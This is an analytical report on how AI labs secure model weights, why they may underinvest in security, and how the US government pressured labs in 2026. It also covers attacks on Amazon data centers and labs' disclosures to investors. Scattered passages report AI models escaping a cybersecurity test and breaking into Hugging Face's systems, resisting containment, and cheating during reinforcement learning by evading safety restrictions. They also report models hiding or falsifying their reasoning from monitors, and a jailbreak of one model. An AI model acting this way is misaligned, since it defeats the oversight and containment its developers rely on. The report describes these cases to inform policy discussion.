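Estimates of the cost of level 5 are rough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most labs at level 2 or 3 and suggested that level 5 could take five years of research and a massive investment. Anthropic has since built prototype environments with extreme security and run some of its work in them to measure how much productivity it loses, but its October 2026 update gives no figure for the loss.

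OpenAI has published more about how security measures delay development, although state hackers were not the reason for its measures. In the summer of 2026, its own models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

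OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. A lab monitoring work on 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more to keep the same pace.

These costs are relevant to state attacks because, according to Thiergart and colleagues, measures against a misbehaving model substantially overlap with measures against a hostile state. For example, a lab that isolates its research network to contain its own AI also makes a spy's work harder. Labs therefore have a private reason to pay for part of their protection against states, since a model that breaks into another company's systems embarrasses the lab that built it.

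### What the labs have promised

None of the three leading labs promises level 5 in its published safety framework.

| Company | Current position | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research | Does not commit to this alone |
| Google (April 2026) | Recommends level 3 when AI substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 when it can replace any of Google's AI research teams | May accept weaker security if it matches that of similar models |
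| OpenAI (April 2025, under revision) | Requires safeguards during development when a model reaches the "Critical" threshold | Does not specify which attackers the safeguards should stop |

Anthropic has narrowed its commitments twice. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to address. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard applies to models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that such people were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing a model's safeguards than by stealing its weights. This argument is reasonable for amateurs, but it leaves a later standard to address the danger from states. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, it described the security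 measures as protecting weights from non-state attackers.

The larger change came in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the earlier policy, the company had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the industry, which includes security at about level 4. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement, the company also cited RAND's judgment that robust protection against states was not yet possible.

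Some of Anthropic's commitments remain, but they depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a lab has the strongest commercial reason to neglect security. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company itself decides what counts as a good argument for safety, so it has almost no meaningful commitments about releases.

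Anthropic also postponed the deadline for its first study of extreme security from May 15 to September 30, 2026, so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It expected those improvements to do more for safety, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had completed most of the study and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had done little on the matching physical security. Its target for the ordinary improvements is July 2027, after when it thinks AI might be able to automate research.

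Google is unusually open about the trade-off between security and innovation. It acknowledges that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but recommends only "level 2+" security for one, partly because stronger security would slow innovation too much. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis, describes this as an improvement on Google's earlier standard for misuse but criticizes the company's reliance on its own judgment. For a model that could replace its researchers, Google accepts the drawbacks of level 4, but says the whole field must adopt it.

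Level 4 may not be enough for such a model. A comment on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, argues that a standard that stops only routine state attacks would be insufficient, because states would want the model badly enough to make stealing it a top priority.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach the "High" threshold, and during development for those that reach the "Critical" one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, asked the company to name the attackers it plans to withstand and to at least aim for the option of level 5. On August 18, 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical threshold,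 so the stricter requirement took effect while OpenAI was revising the rules.

### Why a lab may buy too little security

Suppose, using invented numbers, that strong security cuts the yearly chance that a lab's model weights are stolen from 30 percent to 10 percent. A theft would cost the lab 40 units and everyone else 200, because the thief might use the model for cyberattacks or weapons. Security therefore saves the lab an average of 8 a year and everyone else 40. It costs the lab 15 a year, of which 5 pays for staff and equipment and 10 is profit lost to a less secure rival that releases its models sooner. Because 15 is more than the 8 it would save, the lab does not buy the security, although the total benefit of 48 is more than three times the cost.

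| Policy | Lab's cost | Lab's benefit | Does the lab choose strong security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | No |
| Every rival must have the same security | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Government pays for staff and equipment | 10 | 8 | No |
| Secure labs get contracts worth 8 in profit | 15 | 16 | Yes |

A lab that secures its model against theft could benefit everyone else much less if it acts alone. When two labs have similar models, a thief can take the less protected one, so the danger to the public hardly changes. The careful lab also gains less than it hoped, because it has to compete with whoever stole its rival's model.

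Anthropic's conditional commitments are one response to this problem, but they require each lab to know how secure the others are. Labs have good reason to hide the details of their defenses from attackers, but competitors would need those details to judge how secure a lab is. An outside auditor could inspect several labs and publish only whether each met the standard.

### Rules, public help and purchasing

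A rule that binds every developer addresses the largest cost in the example, the profit lost to a less careful rival. A RAND study of security rules in other sectors, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, found that the bodies behind the rules did not think market forces alone would produce adequate protection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. A policy framework from Anthropic (2026) counts the theft or malicious modification of weights as a "critical safety incident". If a law required labs to report such incidents, a lab could not protect its reputation by keeping quiet about a theft.

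A national rule would not bind foreign competitors. In the example, if more than 3 of the 10 in lost profit went to labs abroad, an American lab would still prefer weaker security and might lobby against the rule. An international agreement would bind more competitors and might remove some of the attackers. Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible shared regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

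Government money alone is less effective, because paying for guards and equipment does not recover the months a lab loses. But other kinds of public help may be essential. Private employers cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting is good enough for level 5. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. If such an effort developed secure chips and building designs for all labs, it could reduce both the delay and the expense. The main risk for a lab is that the government would gain influence over it by vetting its staff and helping design its network.

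Governments can also refuse to buy from insecure labs. RAND's security levels 3 and 4 already include standards that the American government applies to defense contractors and cloud providers, so officials would not have to invent a new system. But a purchasing requirement usually covers only the product the customer buys. A lab could run a well-protected copy of its model for a ministry while keeping a better, unreleased model on a less secure research network. The requirement would have to cover the research network too, and the contracts would have to be large enough to make up for slower research.

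### Security as a selling point

The example may exaggerate the conflict between security and profit. RAND notes that companies have always had a commercial motive to secure their models, and a lab with a good record can win customers who would not trust a careless one. OpenAI treats security partly as a selling point. In November 2026 it announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to test its defenses, and quoted praise from Cathedral's chief executive.

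This argument is strong for the lower levels. A bank or a ministry wants its files to stay private and its service to keep working, and much of what protects those files also protects the weights. But customers have less reason to pay for level 4 or 5. If a foreign state copied a lab's weights without touching customer data, the bank's service would continue. Level 5 could even make the service worse, because it puts security ahead of availability. And the model a state most wants to steal may be one that no customer has bought, because the lab uses it only for its own research.

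## Military contracts and government pressure on AI labs

A lab that fears foreign attack has a reason to move closer to its own government, which has the air defenses, intelligence services and diplomats that a company lacks. But military work can also make an attack more likely. Iran said it hit Amazon's Bahrain site to identify its role in enemy military and intelligence work. A company that serves the military could therefore become a target and need the military's protection even more.

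If fear of attack pushes labs toward their government, they would likely mention their own protection when they accept military work or government conditions. American labs accepted a lot of both in 2026, but mostly because of revenue, legal pressure and politics.

### Military work on shared servers

The Pentagon buys much of its computing from companies that also serve the public. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Pentagon's main cloud program and the networks that connect its forces run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. The military also runs Anthropic's model Claude on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, for some intelligence functions. Several news organizations reported that American forces used Claude during the strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. It is not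 known whether Iran's attacks on Amazon disrupted any military work.

When customers share a data center, one customer's military work endangers all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten customers and one can earn a profit of 5 a year from a military contract. If the contract raises the yearly chance of a strike by 2 percentage points, and a strike would cost each customer 100, the added danger costs each of them 2 a year on average. The customer with the military contract still gains 3 a year, so it signs, but the other nine lose a total of 18.

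Refusing military work does little to protect a lab from state attack if it rents computing power from a cloud provider with military customers. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026, Anthropic's models still ran in data centers owned by Amazon, which was still a military supplier.

### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

The military began using Claude in its operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

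In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which would have removed both limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

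Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reports that officials had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was essential to the military and the other that it was too dangerous to keep.

The other leading labs were negotiating with the Pentagon at the same time. The table gives their positions shortly before the deadline, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

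| Lab | Where the military could use its models | Position on "all lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classified systems, through the software company Palantir | Refused to drop its two limits |
| OpenAI | Unclassified systems | Said classified work would need a new or modified agreement |
| Google | Unclassified systems | Declined to comment |
| xAI | Unclassified systems | Accepted it at every level of secrecy, according to one source |

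Officials told Axios that the military could not argue with a supplier over individual uses of its model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later described a more specific fear, asking "what if this software went down" or refused a request in the middle of a fight (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). Either a missile or a programmer could cause such an outage, but the Pentagon demanded a change in the contract, not better-protected servers. Its demand and Anthropic's refusal both came before March 1, when Iran first hit Amazon's data centers, so neither was a response to that attack.

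Anthropic could easily afford to lose the $200 million contract, which was worth little more than one day's revenue at the company's pace in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a greater financial threat because it also barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic gave the court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

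Even so, Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but a lab that sells mostly to businesses can apparently defy the Pentagon and stay commercially competitive.

### Two courts, two answers

Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives the "supply chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. The Pentagon gave the label to Anthropic, an American supplier, because it feared interference by the company. The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

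A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation on March 26 and set it aside on August 27. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that she found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work the military considered authorized and necessary.

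Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

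The war with Iran influenced the dispute through the courts. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military gets vital AI during an active conflict. A lab may therefore find it hardest to resist its government during a war, which is also when an enemy is most likely to attack its data centers.

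Much of the industry supported Anthropic. TechNet and three other technology trade associations filed a brief on its side. They had a commercial interest, since any of their members might want to refuse a term in a government contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed in support, acting in their personal capacities. In February, workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft had urged their employers to refuse the same demands. Support extended beyond the industry to a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who also filed a brief.

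### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI, by contrast, signed an agreement to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Neither Iran's first attack on Amazon nor its video about OpenAI's campus in Abu Dhabi is likely to have influenced the agreement, which was signed on about February 28, a day before the attack and five weeks before the video.

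The commercial motive is much easier to see. Claude had been the only model on the classified systems, and officials expected replacing it to be extremely disruptive. The first lab to fill the gap could take a large customer from a rival. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic suffer for refusing. A person involved in the Anthropic talks had acknowledged to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for negotiations with the other labs.

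Competition weakened Anthropic's bargaining position in the same way that it discourages a lab from slowing down alone. The Pentagon could replace a lab that refused its terms with a competitor that accepted them.

The evidence that the agreement also made OpenAI a more attractive target is weak. Iran gives military work as a reason for its attacks, but its threat against the Abu Dhabi campus depended on American military action, not on OpenAI's contracts.

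### The models Anthropic withdrew in June

The Commerce Department used export controls to put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, a few days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models, the department barred all foreign nationals from accessing them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in.

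The government reportedly acted partly out of fear that China would use the model. According to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that allowed dangerous use of Mythos 5. White House officials then worried about China's access to the model. RANE does not mention an attack on Anthropic's data centers. Anthropic complied because the law required it to.

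The department lifted the controls on June 30. GovConWire reports that Anthropic had by then made four commitments to work more closely with the government, including one to give it access to models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

A US government order kept Anthropic's best models from customers everywhere for 18 days, which no foreign attack had done to any frontier lab. Anthropic earned an average of about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion over 18 days. It must have lost much less than that because customers could still use its older models. Spreading data centers over several countries helps against missiles, but it gave the company no protection against an order that applied to the models themselves.

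Different parts of the government also treated Anthropic differently. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A lab that hoped to win the government's protection would have to know which department to please.

### Early access for the government

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which labs give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The labs and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using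 a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly does not authorize a licensing requirement.

The order's stated aims include defending computer systems against outside threats and protecting American technology from theft by adversaries, so the threat of foreign hacking is a documented motive for the government. The order does not mention physical attacks on data centers, although Iran had damaged several by then.

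The labs had other reasons to take part. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that companies that join a voluntary program can help write its terms and argue more convincingly against a mandatory one. The labs also want government business, and they had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had let a civilian office of the Commerce Department test their models since 2024, well before Iran attacked a data center.

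On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release by July 8. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said officials had begun deciding which companies could use new models early. Labs had previously chosen those companies themselves, often including large customers. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

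The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the framework a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, so the criticism does not come only from Trump's opponents. The Commerce Department's use of export controls in June supports this criticism, because a lab that declined a "voluntary" request in July knew about it.

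In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who may see its terms. It was also unclear whether participating labs may share their models with foreign governments, a question of particular interest to OpenAI because it sells its models to the government of Abu Dhabi.

A 30-day wait would slow a lab's sales more than its research, because the executive order concerns access before release and does not stop a lab from using a new model internally during that month. Equal waits would leave the labs' order in the market much the same, but officials could change which lab leads by clearing one lab's model in a week and holding another's for a month. Conner warns that a president could use this power to favor a company in which his family has invested.

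### Whether protection leads to control

Some observers expect labs that depend on the state to end up under its direction. Tillipman describes the government as "simultaneously the largest buyer, the rule writer, and the gatekeeper" for its own market. Joining a program may at first only improve a company's chances of winning a contract, but later become a condition for bidding. Security approval for cloud services, for example, began as official guidance, became a practical requirement, and then became law. Contractors can also pass the conditions on to their suppliers, so a lab might have to meet them even without signing a government contract.

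The government could also use protection to impose conditions on AI labs. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Ma, treats Iran's attacks on Amazon as proof that data centers are an extension of national power. Officials who agree might be more willing to defend private data centers, but would probably also want more say over what runs in them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, already argues that a supplier of critical AI cannot reserve control over lawful military uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). A supplier would find that argument harder to resist if the military were guarding its data centers.

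The opposing view is that companies can accept the state's help and still contest how it uses their models. Contractors routinely lobby and sue, as Tillipman notes, and industry pressure narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules and delayed them for years. The early-access period was cut from 90 days to 30 after technology leaders objected. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court while it negotiated with the Commerce Department. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

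Anthropic's example only partly supports this view. The company kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and it did not depend on the military to defend its data centers. A lab that did would have more to lose from a lawsuit.

Renting servers gives labs some protection against this kind of pressure. An air defense battery protects a whole building, so the Pentagon could not leave Anthropic's servers exposed without also exposing Amazon's other customers, which may include the Pentagon itself. Officials can still withhold intelligence warnings from one company while sending them to others. A lab with its own campus or a site on a military base would be in a weaker position, since the government could withdraw the defenses from that lab alone.

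## What spending, company filings and release decisions show

On July 30, 2026, five months after Iranian drones first hit its data centers, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for the year, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, from $200 billion to $220 billion. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive attributed the increase to higher memory prices. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports that management attributed it mainly to investment in AI infrastructure. Both can be true, since AI servers contain a lot of memory. But if memory prices explain the whole increase, it does not show that Amazon is building more than it had intended.

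Actual spending is better evidence. Amazon bought $44.2 billion of property and equipment in the first quarter and $54.2 billion in the second, 68 percent more than a year earlier. To reach $220 billion, it would need to spend more than $120 billion in the second half of the year. AWS revenue grew by 28 percent in the first quarter and 37 percent in the second, and Jassy still expected a capacity shortage in both 2026 and 2027. Investors approved, and the shares rose more than 9 percent after the July announcement.

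The largest cloud providers had also committed a combined total of more than $800 billion to data centers and AI infrastructure, according to Gerut. That total does not show whether Microsoft, Google, Meta or Oracle individually changed its plans after March.

### What a worldwide total can hide

A company could leave the Gulf without any visible effect on these figures. Amazon's whole multiyear Saudi pledge of $5.3 billion is about 2.4 percent of what it plans to spend in 2026 alone. If Amazon had canceled the pledge and changed nothing else, the $20 billion increase, which is almost four times the pledge, would have hidden the cancellation.

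Amazon's published accounts do not help much either. *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report, divides the company's property by line of business and gives one figure for AWS across all countries. That figure grew from $190 billion to $223 billion during the quarter in which Iran attacked, but it combines the damaged sites with the new ones.

Haranas reports that Amazon committed about $18 billion to Louisiana in 2026. Amazon announced $12 billion of it in February, before the first strike, so most of the commitment was not a response to the strikes. It announced the other $6 billion in late summer, at about the time AWS confirmed the opening date of its Saudi region. AWS's chief executive was still optimistic about the Gulf after the strikes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*.

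Spending also responds slowly to new dangers. At the end of March, Amazon had signed $106 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and it owed another $104 billion under purchase agreements it could not cancel, many of them for electricity. A company that grew worried in March would still have to honor most such contracts, so its spending in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of its concern than its spending in 2026.

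Even a clear answer would be a limited test of deterrence, because Iran attacked Amazon for reasons unrelated to how fast any lab was working.

### A lab's new contract with Amazon

New contracts are more informative, because the companies signed them knowing about the danger. In late April, about three weeks after Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Fortune (2026) reports that the agreement secures up to 5 gigawatts of capacity using Amazon's own chips. Anthropic evidently still considered Amazon a suitable supplier, even though it was a target. It may have thought Amazon's American sites were safe from Iran, which was reasonable.

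Amazon offered Anthropic up to $20 billion of financing, but the money becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity. If an attack destroyed a half-finished site, Anthropic could therefore lose access to some of the money as well as the chips.

Such a delay would also hurt Amazon as a shareholder. At the end of March, it valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at about $74 billion. A landlord normally loses only some rent when a lab is delayed, but Amazon's stake would also lose value if investors decided that Anthropic had fallen behind. This gives Amazon a stronger reason than an ordinary landlord has to protect the sites Anthropic uses and to replace lost capacity quickly. It also gives Amazon a reason to want Anthropic to keep racing.

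### What Amazon recorded as a loss

Amazon recorded a charge for the attacks in its first-quarter report, under "other operating expense", which rose to $447 million from $308 million a year earlier. Amazon says this expense was mainly "charges associated with damaged data centers in the Middle East", write-downs of other assets, and the gradual write-off of intangible assets such as patents, but it gives no separate amount for the data centers. If the other items stayed the same as a year earlier, the strikes would account for the $139 million increase. If the other items shrank, the charge for the strikes could be several hundred million dollars, which would fit the Tony Blair Institute's estimate of the damage.

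| Amazon, first quarter of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expense line that includes the damaged data centers | $0.4 billion |
| AWS's operating profit | $14.2 billion |
| Gains on its investment in Anthropic | nearly $17 billion |
| Capital spending | $43.2 billion |

The entire expense line is less than Amazon's average daily capital spending that quarter, about $480 million. Amazon's paper gains on Anthropic were nearly 40 times the expense line. For Amazon's shareholders, Anthropic's rise in value mattered far more in those three months than the first successful attack on an American cloud provider's buildings.

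The charge is only part of what the attacks cost Amazon. The quarter ended on March 31, before the April and July attacks in Bahrain and before AWS concluded that it could not recover some of the data. The customer bills that Amazon waived would normally appear as lower sales rather than as part of the charge.

The accounts also would not show whether a company fears future attacks. American accounting rules let a company record a loss when damage has probably already happened, but not set aside a reserve for attacks it expects. A company that was certain Iran would strike again next year would report the same expense as one that thought the danger had passed.

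Amazon describes the damage to data centers blandly, in a sentence that does not mention Iran, drones or a war. The company specifically names memory chips in its list of things that could upset its forecasts, but an attack would presumably come under "world events".

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26, eight months into a war in which states had repeatedly attacked data centers. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports the company's warning that its products could pose an existential risk to humanity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also highlights the risks from the Pentagon dispute and Dario Amodei's reputation. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlights a warning that models could develop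 too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing discusses cyber threats connected with China, limits on serving Chinese customers, and possible retaliation by Beijing against American models. Anthropic also warns that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors elsewhere "innovate and scale faster". In that passage, the foreign rival is a reason to keep up the pace, because the danger to Anthropic is losing customers.

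Headlines about the filing did not mention missiles, but press coverage of 90 pages cannot show what the company left out. A paragraph about war, if the filing has one, would not mean much either. Investors who lose money can sue a company that hid a danger it knew about, so lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, describes such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered mock risk factors about the collapse of civilization before the real ones were public.

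On the opposite view, legal liability makes these warnings more credible. The State of AI, an industry website, argues that Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk, since this set it apart from other labs, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement of what management believes could go wrong. A warning in a prospectus is therefore good evidence that managers think something is possible, but little evidence of how likely they think it is or whether they have changed any plans because of it.

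The timing gave Anthropic another reason for restraint. In June, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, what the prospectus would have to show to justify a $965 billion valuation. At that valuation, a warning that lowered the share price by 5 percent would cost shareholders $48 billion, more than the cost of the whole 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business.

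A prospectus from OpenAI would be a stronger test, because Iran has specifically threatened the Abu Dhabi campus built for the company. Semafor names two law firms working on OpenAI's share offering. If OpenAI described the threat in detail, and especially if it said how much of its planned capacity was at the campus, investors would learn more than they could from a general sentence about geopolitical conflict.

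### Whether Anthropic could afford to slow down

Anthropic's filing shows that it has more room to slow down than its growth suggests. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It spent about $12 billion on computing for research and customers in the first half of 2026, so at that rate the money would last more than five years even without any sales. However, its commitments to buy computing are much larger and would continue during a pause.

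Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could not easily stop it either. The co-founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the business can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people it affects against those of its shareholders.

If Anthropic feared a preventive attack, it would have the money and legal freedom to slow down for a while, but it does not want to slow down alone.

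### Why labs are considering holding models back

Some people inside the labs do want to slow down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies.

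The reasons Mills reports for employees wanting to stop concern the models themselves, and would apply even without a threat from foreign states. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. More capable models get better at cheating during reinforcement learning, including by evading safety restrictions. Researchers used to check a model by reading the reasoning it wrote out, but the most advanced models have begun to hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

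An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. This comes closer to a response to the threat of attack, but "security" could mean preventing theft, containing the model, or both. The spokesperson was answering questions about models that are hard to control, so containment is at least as likely a reason as defense against foreign spies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

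The labs are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would reduce the risk from careless customers but could increase the danger of a preventive attack. A state that fears AI doing AI research would worry most about a powerful model working full time inside the lab that built it, and foreign governments would find it harder to judge a model that outsiders could not use. Halting training would reduce the danger if the lab could prove it had stopped. Employees are discussing both measures despite their nearly opposite effects on the danger of attack, which suggests that this danger has not been a major part of the discussion.

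The labs' publicity also suggests that they do not fear being singled out as the leader, since a lab with that fear would keep quiet about its best unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Customers, recruits and foreign intelligence services can all learn from these announcements that the labs have much better models than the ones they sell.

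### What lab leaders have said

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now argue publicly for a slower pace, and the reasons Mills quotes again concern control. OpenAI's Sam Altman praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research, which aims to make models behave as intended, wrote that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". He was responding to an essay by Amodei on the pace of frontier AI, and Amodei repeated the theme when Anthropic listed its shares.

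One lab leader, Alexandr Wang, has written at length about preventive attack. With Hendrycks and Schmidt, he published the MAIM proposal, the best-known account of the threat. Yet about three months later he chose to leave the daily running of Scale AI to lead a new project at Meta named for superintelligence, when several companies were already trying to build superintelligence first. The move did not strictly contradict the proposal, which concerned bids for dominance, since Wang may not have seen a company selling AI to consumers as making such a bid.
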